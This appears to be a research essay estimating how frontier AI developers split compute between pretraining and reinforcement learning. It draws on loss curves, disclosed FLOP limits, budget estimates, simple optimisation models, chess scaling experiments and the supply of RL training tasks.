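In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities. They fitted two straight lines and found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. The multiple depends on the fit, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as 4 to 10. By November OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model.

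A lower loss can come from more compute, or from better algorithms and data that get more out of each FLOP. You can't tell which from the loss alone, because a model trained with ten times the compute can have the same loss as one trained with twice the compute and methods five times as efficient. But the ratio of RL to pretraining compute depends on which it was. Suppose OpenAI's RL compute had just matched GPT-4o's pretraining compute, at an estimated 3.8e25 FLOP. The same RL stage would be only 10% of pretraining if the new base model took ten times as much compute, but would still match it if the whole improvement came from better methods.

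gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues that it was probably both. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, during which its research and its supply of chips kept growing. It then fixed the problem and applied everything at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research, and the bend in the loss curve falls at about that time. Another five or six months separate it from the base behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a further large run. The explanation fits the dates well, but the dates can't show how much of the improvement came from compute.

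The acceleration could also be partly an effect of how OpenAI measures loss. It tests its models on a small set of code from its own codebase, and Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but points out that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, so their losses aren't comparable if OpenAI didn't correct for this. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so the change could distort the flat part of the curve more easily than the steep part. A shift in training data towards code would also lower the loss on this test more than it improved the model in general.

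Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too. It was 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. METR considers the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

According to Techkoll, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows faster progress from the point where OpenAI's loss begins to drop. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and the quality of the base model has shifted over time at OpenAI. Reasoning RL trains this skill, so one possible reading is that gains from RL slowed in 2026 just as gains from pretraining picked up, which would keep the overall rate of progress steady. RL gains could have slowed because RL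 compute reached its ceiling, but they could equally have slowed because of diminishing returns while RL compute kept growing. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its research reports.

### Claude models below 1e26 FLOP

Anthropic has come closest to disclosing an amount of compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, its co-founder and chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to 机器之心's report on the post, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many took much less.

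It is unclear from McCandlish's wording whether this includes RL. The legal background suggests that it does. California's SB 53, one of the laws that use 1e26 FLOP to identify frontier models, counts RL and other later training towards the threshold, and a company executive who picks that number probably has the legal definition in mind. Kaplan's article is slight evidence that it doesn't. He argues that the total FLOP of a single training run no longer indicates how capable a model is, but that a developer still needs vast amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. He may think of RL as separate from the run, or he may only mean that RL is one of the things that make compute valuable.

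If the figure includes RL, both stages together took less than 1e26 FLOP. An RL stage at parity would then have used less than 5e25 FLOP, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for all of Grok 4. Most Claude models could have reached parity and still used less RL compute than the level the 2025 essay took as the frontier. If the figure covers only pretraining, it sets no limit on RL, and a small pretraining run would make parity easier to reach.

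Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's 2025 models Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 used 5e25 and 1.5e26 FLOP. McCandlish's statement is about 2026 models, so it doesn't directly contradict these estimates. But an Opus model that kept up with the frontier's fivefold yearly growth would have used about 7.5e26 FLOP by mid-2026. If McCandlish's "most" includes the largest models, that figure is at least 7.5 times too high. Opus 4 may have used less compute than Epoch AI's central estimate, since the range goes down to 5e25 FLOP. Anthropic may also have stopped scaling up individual runs because better methods made it unnecessary, as Kaplan's account implies. He says algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities, and that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26 FLOP.

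The loss of Anthropic's models fell more from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the 2026 models than it had in the previous two years. If 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4e25 FLOP, a model trained with under 1e26 FLOP used less than three times as much compute. This is the best evidence that efficiency can lower loss quickly without a matching increase in compute. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI, which has published no comparable limit on training compute and may have relied more on larger runs.

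### The ratios by model

The table gives each model's RL compute divided by its pretraining compute, in order of release. Where a developer reported only a combined figure for all post-training, the true RL ratio is somewhat lower than the one shown.

| Model | Release | RL ÷ pretraining | Unit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Under 0.2 | Training compute | Low; an outside guess |
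| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.053 | Chip-hours | High; DeepSeek published both figures |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 0.002 to 0.005 | FLOP | Medium; depends on the length of answers |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About 0.1 | Probably chip time | Low; inferred from Grok 4's slide |
| o3 | April 2025 | Unknown; ten times o1's RL compute | Not stated | Medium for the tenfold increase |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 1 | Probably chip time | Medium; xAI gave no unit |
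| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.2 to 0.3, or 1 if the slide shows FLOP | FLOP | Low; depends on assumed utilisation |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 0.1, all post-training | Cost | High as a minimum |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | Over 1, all post-training | "Compute" | Medium; another developer's base model |
| Most 2026 Claude models | 2026 | Unknown; total under 1e26 FLOP | FLOP | Medium for the total, which may exclude RL |
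| Beam's coding and reasoning specialist | October 2026 | 2.2 | Chip-hours | High; Reflection published both figures |
| Beam's coding and reasoning specialist | October 2026 | 0.25 to more than 3 | FLOP | Low; depends on assumed utilisation |

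## Company-wide spending on pretraining and reinforcement learning

Among developers that ran both stages themselves, Reflection has disclosed the highest ratio of RL to pretraining for a single model, at 2.2 in chip-hours. The ratio can be much higher across a whole company, because a lot of RL never goes directly into a released model. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together put 67% of their compute into pretraining and 5% into post-training and RL in the first quarter of 2024. For the last quarter of 2026, it estimates 7% for pretraining and 55% for post-training and RL, a ratio of almost 8.

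Lambert showed the chart in a talk in November 2026 and credited it to SemiAnalysis via the news site OfficeChai. The slide labels the later quarters as estimates but doesn't mark where the estimates begin. The last quarter was only about half over at the time, so its figure is at least partly a forecast. The slide also omits the original publication, how SemiAnalysis arrived at the split, and whether the shares are of chip time, money or FLOP.

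The chart could have come from *Tokenomics Model*, a product SemiAnalysis sells. The model counts the chips available to each large buyer, calculates how many tokens they can produce, and compares that with usage and revenue. Usage and revenue provide some check on the compute that goes to customers, but the model derives training demand from "architecture development and expected returns", which are harder to observe. Its public description mentions a split between inference and training, but not one between pretraining and RL. The split between pretraining and RL could be based on anything from conversations with staff to a rule of thumb.

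The shares also hide how fast the total grew. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses reported cloud spending of $6.8 billion for OpenAI and $2.5 billion for Anthropic in 2024. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned compute spending at about $50 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Applying SemiAnalysis's first and last shares to these totals gives a rough idea of the amounts:

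| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | 2024 | Late 2026, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | $9.3 billion | About $90 billion |
| Pretraining | $6.2 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Post-training and RL | $0.5 billion | $50 billion |

On these figures, pretraining spending didn't fall, and it probably rose, because the 2024 column applies the first quarter's 67% share to the whole year and the share was presumably lower by December. RL spending grew about a hundredfold, or tenfold every 14 months on average. This is much slower than the tenfold increase between o1 and o3, partly because the RL category already included ordinary chatbot post-training in early 2024.

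### Why the company's ratio can exceed its models' ratios

Suppose a developer spends 100 million chip-hours pretraining a base model and 50 million on pretraining experiments. It makes three models from that base, each with a final RL run of 40 million chip-hours. Before each final run, it spends 80 million on trial runs, failed runs and generating examples.

RL ÷ pretraining for each model: 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4

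RL ÷ pretraining for the company: 3 × (40 + 80) ÷ (100 + 50) = 2.4

The company spends more than twice as much on RL as on pretraining, even though every model's RL compute is well below its pretraining compute. This is because it pays for the base model once and uses it three times, and because it does more preparatory work for RL than for pretraining.

OpenAI reportedly did the first of these when it built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on GPT-4o. There is also some evidence for the second. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI scales up RL in many areas in parallel, including agents that operate websites, mathematics and code, and the consumer version of ChatGPT. It then feeds data from these programmes into *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and the main post-training. A rollout from one programme can therefore help train a different model, and the compute used to generate that rollout won't be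 included in the model's own final RL run.

Preparing tasks takes compute too. To build SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, researchers started from 450,000 proposed code changes and kept 21,336. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each candidate task, and a program then checked that the tests failed before the correct solution and passed after it. Trial runs to find out which tasks improve the model can take a lot of compute, because rollouts on the longest tasks probably run to millions of tokens, by Lambert's estimate. Microsoft AI, which Lambert doesn't count as a frontier developer, logged a million rollouts in one day of a production run.

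Total development compute can rise while the final training run shrinks. Epoch AI thinks this probably happened between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Final runs as a share of research compute

Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. In March 2026 Denain and Wu compared this with two Chinese developers that had just disclosed their research spending in order to go public:

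| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The research totals for the Chinese companies come from their filings. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu took the estimated FLOP of each model released in a matching period one quarter later, since companies pay for compute months before a release. They converted FLOP into dollars 50,000 times, each time drawing values from ranges for utilisation and chip prices. Each repetition applied shared assumptions about utilisation and price across the models, so an error in those assumptions doesn't average out and can move a company's whole share up or down.

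MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That lower share is probably too low, because the research total still includes work on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its filing includes payments to outside compute providers but not the cost of research on its own hardware.

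A developer that follows the frontier should need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to show whether the explanation is right.

All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. The OpenAI figure is for 2024, before most of the growth in RL, and none of the figures separates RL research from pretraining research.

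OpenAI's 2024 spending figures help to interpret SemiAnalysis's chart. OpenAI's final training runs that year cost about 7% of its $6.8 billion cloud bill. SemiAnalysis could hardly have arrived at 67% for pretraining by counting only final runs, so the category must include a great deal of research. OpenAI spent $5 billion of the bill on research, which left about 26% for serving customers and everything else. SemiAnalysis's chart has a similar share, 28%, left after pretraining and post-training in early 2024. That leaves little room for a separate category of experiments, so most of them are probably included in the two training categories. Most of the 55% for post-training and RL in late 2026 could also be research.

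Research outside the final run doesn't by itself explain why the company-wide ratio differs from the ratio for individual models. If final runs took 10% of both the RL budget and the pretraining budget, they would have the same 8-to-1 ratio as the company. Either final runs must take a much smaller share of the RL budget than of the pretraining budget, or the developer must reuse its base models.

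### Can Anthropic's models be under 1e26 FLOP?

The SemiAnalysis estimate looks hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took under 1e26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish has since clarified that the 1e26 figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (backslashN, 2026). If RL and pretraining used equal compute in those models, the RL stage took less than 5e25 FLOP.

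Suppose Anthropic's split matches the combined estimate for late 2026, and apply it to the $10 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter. At $2 per H100-hour and 3% utilisation, the quarter's RL comes to:

$10 billion × 0.55 ÷ $2 = 2.75 billion chip-hours

2.75 billion × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 × 0.03 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

That is only six times the 5e25 FLOP limit, even though it cost $5.5 billion. At 10% utilisation, the same spending would yield 1e27 FLOP, or 20 times the limit. Low utilisation therefore explains much of the apparent conflict, and research and repeated runs must explain the rest.

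One way of dividing the quarter is consistent with all the estimates. It assumes that half of the pretraining budget goes to final runs and that final RL runs get the same amount of money. It also assumes that utilisation is 23% for pretraining and 3% for RL, the middle values for the two stages.

| Use of compute | Share | Cost | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, final runs | 3.5% | $0.35 billion | 1.4e26 |
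| Pretraining, research | 3.5% | $0.35 billion | 1.4e26 |
| RL, final runs | 3.5% | $0.35 billion | 1.9e25 |
| RL, research, data and other runs | 51.5% | $5.15 billion | 2.8e26 |
| Serving customers and other uses | 38% | $3.8 billion | – |

In the table, final runs get 11% of the research budget, close to Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. Their 1.6e26 FLOP is enough to train two models in a single quarter, each using less than 1e26 FLOP. For each model, RL and pretraining would take equal chip time, but RL would use only about 13% as many FLOP. The company as a whole would spend eight times as much on RL as on pretraining. The table shows that the estimates can all be true together, but other ways of dividing the budget would work too.

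This division requires that only 6% of RL compute goes into final runs, compared with half of pretraining compute, which is odd. Trial runs, synthetic data and the way SemiAnalysis classifies the work could each explain some of the difference. For example, if Anthropic trains several specialist models with RL and distils them into the one it releases, SemiAnalysis might count the specialists' RL as post-training while Anthropic leaves it out of the released model's total. Anthropic hasn't published its counting rules in enough detail to tell.

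The largest models may also account for some of the missing compute. McCandlish's statement covers only "most" of the year's releases, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Mythos and Fable could therefore have used more. Nesov considers 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5, and a pretraining run of that size would use the table's entire pretraining budget for the quarter. Unreleased models, which the statement doesn't cover, could take much more.

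OpenAI may differ from Anthropic too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges that it can't see their data. If so, OpenAI's final runs could be several times larger than Anthropic's, and fewer of them would account for its share of the RL budget.

Utilisation would be the easiest of these explanations to check, because a developer could publish its average utilisation for one complete RL run, including generation, without revealing the model's size or the tasks. Outsiders can partly check whether a base model was reused by comparing pretraining losses, but Nesov suspects that both companies also continue pretraining existing models, which lowers the loss without training a new model from scratch. Research spending may become visible as more AI companies go public, but filings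 like MiniMax's give one total for research compute, so separating RL trials from pretraining trials would require the companies' own job records.

### When the lines cross

Lambert's description of the chart gives the first and last values but not the quarter in which RL passes pretraining, which can be roughly estimated from those values. Pretraining's share starts 62 percentage points above RL's and ends 48 points below it, a change of 110 points in 11 quarters. If both shares change linearly, the gap changes by 10 points a quarter and RL passes pretraining in the third quarter of 2025. The estimate is the same if the ratio of RL to pretraining instead grows by a constant factor each quarter.

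The shares probably didn't change that smoothly. If they hardly moved before o1's full release in December 2024 and then changed steadily, they would cross around the end of 2025. If nearly all the change happened by the end of 2025, they would cross in the first quarter of 2025. Company-wide parity therefore falls between early 2025 and early 2026, if SemiAnalysis's first and last values are about right.

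If the shares measure chip time, these dates are for parity in chip time, and parity in FLOP comes later. If the ratio of RL to pretraining grows by a constant factor, parity in FLOP arrives in the second quarter of 2026 with a 3.5-fold difference in utilisation, and in the fourth quarter with a sevenfold difference. In the sevenfold case, the two companies could spend eight times as much on RL as on pretraining and still be only just past parity in FLOP.

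Reinforcement learning would reach parity with pretraining earlier if the comparison included money spent on training tasks, which a split of compute leaves out. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* reports SemiAnalysis's view that the leading developers' budgets for RL data will exceed $10 billion in 2026, with some software-engineering tasks costing more than $10,000 each.

RL's lead over pretraining in late 2026 is more reliable than the date it overtook pretraining. For the two shares to be equal in late 2026, SemiAnalysis would have to have counted 24 percentage points of pretraining as RL. The shares were closer in 2025, so a smaller error could change the estimated crossing date. If 10 points of pretraining were counted as RL that year, the straight-line estimate of the crossing would move two quarters later.

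Neither result has much independent support. Lambert's claim that RL now takes most of a frontier developer's compute relies on SemiAnalysis's chart. The Chinese report describes a SemiAnalysis podcast. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) talks with SemiAnalysis's founder about developers moving compute from inference to research. These accounts could be well informed, but they all reflect one firm's view of budgets that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published.

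The combined figure can also hide a difference between the two companies. OpenAI accounted for about 70% of their cloud spending in 2025, so a crossing that year would mostly reflect OpenAI's spending, and Anthropic's crossing could have come later. Alibaba and Google were further behind. In January 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that post-training used about 5% as much compute as pretraining for Alibaba's Qwen models, and probably less for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch. Google had increased post-training compute for Gemini 3, but SemiAnalysis still thought it was small compared with what other leading developers were spending.

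## Whether developers have reason to spend up to parity or past it

Developers have no reason to aim for parity, though it is a convenient marker for outsiders. A developer with a fixed budget does best when the last dollar spent on pretraining improves the model as much as the last dollar spent on RL. If another dollar would bring more improvement in one than in the other, the developer should move money there. The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute at which the two balance can be below, at or above one.

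A simple model shows what the ratio depends on. Suppose a tenfold increase in pretraining spending (P) adds *a* points to a model's score, and a tenfold increase in RL spending (R) adds *b* points:

score = constant + a × log10 P + b × log10 R

An extra dollar of pretraining then adds an amount proportional to a ÷ P, and an extra dollar of RL adds an amount proportional to b ÷ R. Setting these equal gives the best split:

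R ÷ P = b ÷ a

If a tenfold increase in spending adds 6 points in pretraining and 3 points in RL, a developer with $300 million should spend $200 million on pretraining and $100 million on RL. Parity is the best split only if a tenfold increase adds the same number of points in both stages. These returns also explain why RL could grow so fast at first. With $200 million in pretraining and only $2 million in RL, an extra dollar of RL adds 50 times as much as an extra dollar of pretraining, even though RL has half the return per tenfold increase.

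Cheaper RL doesn't change the best split of money between RL and pretraining in this model. If better software doubles the FLOP that each RL dollar buys, the score rises by the same amount at every level of spending, so the gain from an extra dollar stays the same. The ratio of RL to pretraining FLOP changes with efficiency, and it stays below the ratio of spending as long as RL's utilisation is lower than pretraining's.

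### Ord's estimate of RL's returns

In October 2025 Toby Ord estimated that RL needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers. He based the estimate on two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. Over the roughly hundredfold range each chart covers, extra inference raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra RL raises it from about 33% to 66%. A tenfold increase in RL therefore raises accuracy about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference, so going from 20% to 80% through RL takes four tenfold increases instead of two.

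To compare pretraining with inference and RL, Ord uses other researchers' estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. On these figures, tenfold increases in pretraining, inference and RL compute produce gains in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

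The best split between pretraining and RL depends on the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, so the factor of a million is not a reason to give up on RL. RL's gain per tenfold increase is a third of pretraining's, so RL should get a third as much money, or a quarter of the training budget. Ord's figures therefore support raising RL compute, but stopping some way short of parity. He expected about one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. One person who replied to his essay guessed that pretraining's advantage would be 1.5- to 2-fold instead of threefold, partly because developers would invest in better training tasks. RL's best share of the budget would then be 33% to 40%.

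Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are too limited to support the 10,000-fold figure, and that the slopes can change a lot with the training method. In one published comparison, a newer RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, although the comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3. Doubling the RL slope in Ord's figures would raise RL's best share from 25% to 40%. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it made o1 and o3, because RL was still a small part of the total cost.

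Ord argues, in part, that RL helps mainly by teaching models to use longer answers, so the developer or its customers pay for the extra length every time the model runs. That counts against RL compared with pretraining. But the extra cost may not last long, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. If such reductions continue, RL that leads to longer answers becomes easier to justify. They could slow down, though, because very small models may never be good at general work, and benchmarks tend to overstate the ability of small models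 trained on a larger model's output.

### Splitting a budget in chess

The simple model treats pretraining and RL as separate sources of improvement. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the two interact. They used chess because models small enough to train many times can still play it reasonably well. They pretrained models on records of human games to predict the next move instead of the next word. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play and ran RL on chess puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

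They ran RL on 36 pretrained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and fitted one formula to the results:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(parameters, pretraining tokens) × log10(RL compute ÷ 1e20)

The function f gives the score after 1e20 FLOP of RL, and it is higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and it grows with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size. More pretraining therefore raises both the score a model reaches with a given amount of RL and the gain from each further increase.

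Shen and colleagues then used the formula to search for the best split of a budget between pretraining and RL. They tried about 400 splits for each combination of 13 model sizes and 260 total budgets between 1e17 and 1e21 FLOP. RL's best share rose from about 20% of the total for a 50-million-parameter model (an RL-to-pretraining ratio of 0.25) to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one (a ratio of 0.39). RL's share also rose in the real training runs. Among the 20-million-parameter models, it went from 5% to 32% along the line of best results.

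RL's share of compute should rise with the budget because pretraining has diminishing returns. A barely pretrained model gains little from RL, so a small budget should go mostly to pretraining. Once the model predicts moves well, further pretraining lowers its loss only slightly, and RL becomes the better use of extra compute.

The best split also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The 20% to 28% figures are for solving a puzzle in one attempt. If one success in 16 attempts is enough, RL helps the larger models very little, and more pretraining is often the better choice. The predicted score is also nearly flat around the best split, so a developer could be well away from it and hardly notice. The ratios that developers actually use are therefore weak evidence of the best ratio.

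By the paper's pretraining fit, going from 50 million to 680 million parameters takes about 60 times more compute, so RL's share rises by 4 or 5 percentage points per tenfold increase. If that trend held from 1e21 FLOP, where the share is 28%, up to Grok 4's estimated 5e26, the share would reach 53%, just past parity.

That number is unreliable because Grok 4's estimated compute is 500,000 times the largest budget in the search, and the formula is already inaccurate over much smaller steps. When Shen and colleagues predicted the 680-million-parameter runs using only the smaller models, the typical error was 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, about three times the error for the other sizes. The formula also assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount to the score, which must eventually fail because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles.

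The best split between pretraining and RL may also differ between chess and language. Pretraining loss falls much faster with additional data in chess (an exponent of 0.68, compared with about 0.28 for language models), so pretraining could stop being worthwhile at a quite different point in language. The chess models have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world, and a program can check every move exactly. In a smaller test with a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, longer pretraining again led to higher scores after RL and faster gains from RL. This supports the idea that the stages reinforce each other, but the test covered only one model size and did not establish the best split for language models.

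### The ceiling on a fixed model

RL on one base model also runs into a limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* describes its progress with an S-shaped curve. Gains come slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again:

score − starting score = (A − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent so far. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is and was about 2 for the paper's best training recipe. The table shows how much of the possible gain the model has made at different amounts of compute.

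| RL compute | Share of possible gain if B = 1 | Share of possible gain if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the midpoint | 9% | 1% |
| The midpoint | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the midpoint | 67% | 80% |
| 10 times the midpoint | 91% | 99% |
| 100 times the midpoint | 99% | 99.99% |

With B at 2, increasing RL compute tenfold from the midpoint brings 49% of the possible gain, and the next tenfold increase brings 1%. A developer at 10 times the midpoint has almost no reason to spend more on the same kind of RL, whether its RL compute is 5% or 500% of its pretraining compute.

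The researchers tested the curve on mathematics problems kept out of training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely predicted the rest. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours predicted the result at 45,000. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. These predictions are good, but they extend to only two to three times the compute used to fit the curves, and a developer deciding whether to pay for a tenfold increase needs a much longer extrapolation.

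It can also be hard to tell how close a model is to its ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on a reasoning model with 35 billion active parameters, describes steady gains of this kind over thousands of RL steps. Such gains show that RL is still working, but the model could be far from its ceiling or about to slow down. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their smallest models, because the larger ones would have needed about ten times more RL to level off.

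A developer near the ceiling can raise it instead of extending the run. Some changes that do this take very little extra compute. In the 8-billion-parameter experiments, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Other changes take more compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but led to a higher final score, and larger batches of attempts had a similar effect. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, methods that look best in a short run can fall behind in a long one, so finding which changes raise the ceiling may take a lot of experiments.

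The ceiling also depends on the base model. The larger mixture-of-experts model beat the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. In chess, the estimated ceilings for ten models of the same size ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. As gains from RL on one base model level off, developers have more reason to pretrain a better one, which RL can then improve further. The best ratio of RL to pretraining compute could therefore rise while a developer keeps the same base model and fall when the developer replaces it.

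OpenAI's long reliance on GPT-4o roughly fits this pattern, but it may not have been a choice. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI was having problems with pretraining. A developer that can't get a better base model to work may spend more on RL than it otherwise would.

### Could one stage take nearly all the compute?

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, argues that the best ratio can drift a long way as budgets grow. If pretraining and RL have different returns, the ratio rises or falls without limit, and eventually nearly all the compute should go to one of them. Under the logarithmic model at the start of this section this doesn't happen, because the best ratio is b ÷ a at every budget. It does happen if the returns follow power laws, as pretraining loss does. Take a case in which each stage reduces its own part of a model's remaining errors:

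remaining errors = P^−0.3 + R^−0.2

The best R then grows in proportion to P^1.08. RL's share of compute rises despite its weaker returns, because the errors it reduces shrink more slowly and come to make up most of those that remain. If RL and pretraining were two ways of gaining the same ability, the one with weaker returns could lose share. The ratio could therefore move in either direction even if RL scales worse than pretraining.

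The drift may also be slow. In this example, a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute raises the best ratio of RL to pretraining by a factor of only 1.8. Nesov similarly argues that the ratio that matters in practice is the one for training runs between 1e26 and 1e29 FLOP, since developers won't soon reach budgets large enough for the extreme case.

Nesov also expects each stage to get a minimum of 10% to 30% of compute, because they teach different things. RL can train a model in a specific working environment and teach it skills that it can't pick up from ordinary text. Pretraining gives it broad knowledge that would be very slow to learn from scored attempts. The need for both kinds of learning can matter more than which stage gives better returns on the abilities they share. In Nesov's example, RL's best share at 1e28 FLOP is only 5% for abilities that either stage could teach,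 but developers give it 70% of their compute because abilities that only RL can teach have become more valuable.

The best reason to spend past parity is probably that many skills need RL, each with its own training runs and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use eight times as much compute for RL as for pretraining. On returns alone, that would make sense only if a tenfold increase in RL compute brought eight times the gain of a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and Ord's figures suggest that it brings a smaller gain. The number of skills that need RL could explain the ratio without such high returns.

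A shortage of text could also push developers past parity. Nesov expects natural text to run short for pretraining runs of about 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, while RL can keep producing new attempts. A developer that can't use more pretraining compute has to spend any additional money elsewhere, even if RL's returns are poor.

The gains from RL can also carry over to a new base model. Microsoft AI collects attempts from its RL runs and fine-tunes a new base model on them before continuing RL. About a million examples were enough for the new model to match the old one's performance. RL compute can therefore build up over several base models, which makes it easier to justify a large RL run on a base model that the developer will soon replace. But the developer can also skip much of the RL that the new model would otherwise need, so the final model's own RL compute may be lower.

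### Whether there are enough good tasks

All of this assumes that developers have enough suitable tasks to turn more RL compute into more learning. Josh You listed a shortage of such tasks as one way his 2025 projection could fail, and figures from Microsoft AI show how much the shortage varies between fields.

At 8 operations per parameter instead of 6, RL needs about three-quarters as many tokens as pretraining to match it in FLOP. Microsoft AI trained its base model on 33.55 trillion tokens, so parity would take about 25 trillion RL tokens. It makes up to 128 attempts at each problem and has more than 5 million problems in mathematics, science and similar subjects:

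5 million problems × 128 attempts × 39,000 tokens ≈ 25 trillion tokens

A single pass through this collection could be enough for parity, if every problem were useful and the attempts averaged 39,000 tokens. Software engineering has far fewer tasks. Microsoft AI started with 102 million public *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program's code, and filtered them in stages:

| Stage | Tasks left |
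|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million |
| Accepted changes that include tests and are linked to a reported issue | 4.87 million |
| An AI agent could build a working copy of the software | 2.08 million |
| Tests failed before the correct change and passed after it | 745,452 |
| Passed the final checks | 265,617 |

Only about one in 380 became a training task. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. Microsoft's collection of 265,617 tasks is more than ten times as large. At 128 attempts per task and 100,000 tokens per attempt, reaching 25 trillion tokens would still take over seven passes through the whole collection.

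Repeating tasks works for a while. The 8-billion-parameter model kept improving over several passes through the same mathematics problems. But a model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves, so Microsoft AI first has the model attempt each problem 16 times and drops those it solves less than 5% or more than 80% of the time. As the model improves, more tasks become too easy. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* reports a higher performance ceiling when a run permanently drops problems that the model solves at least 90% of the time. Each tenfold increase in RL compute is therefore likely to need harder tasks as well as more of them.

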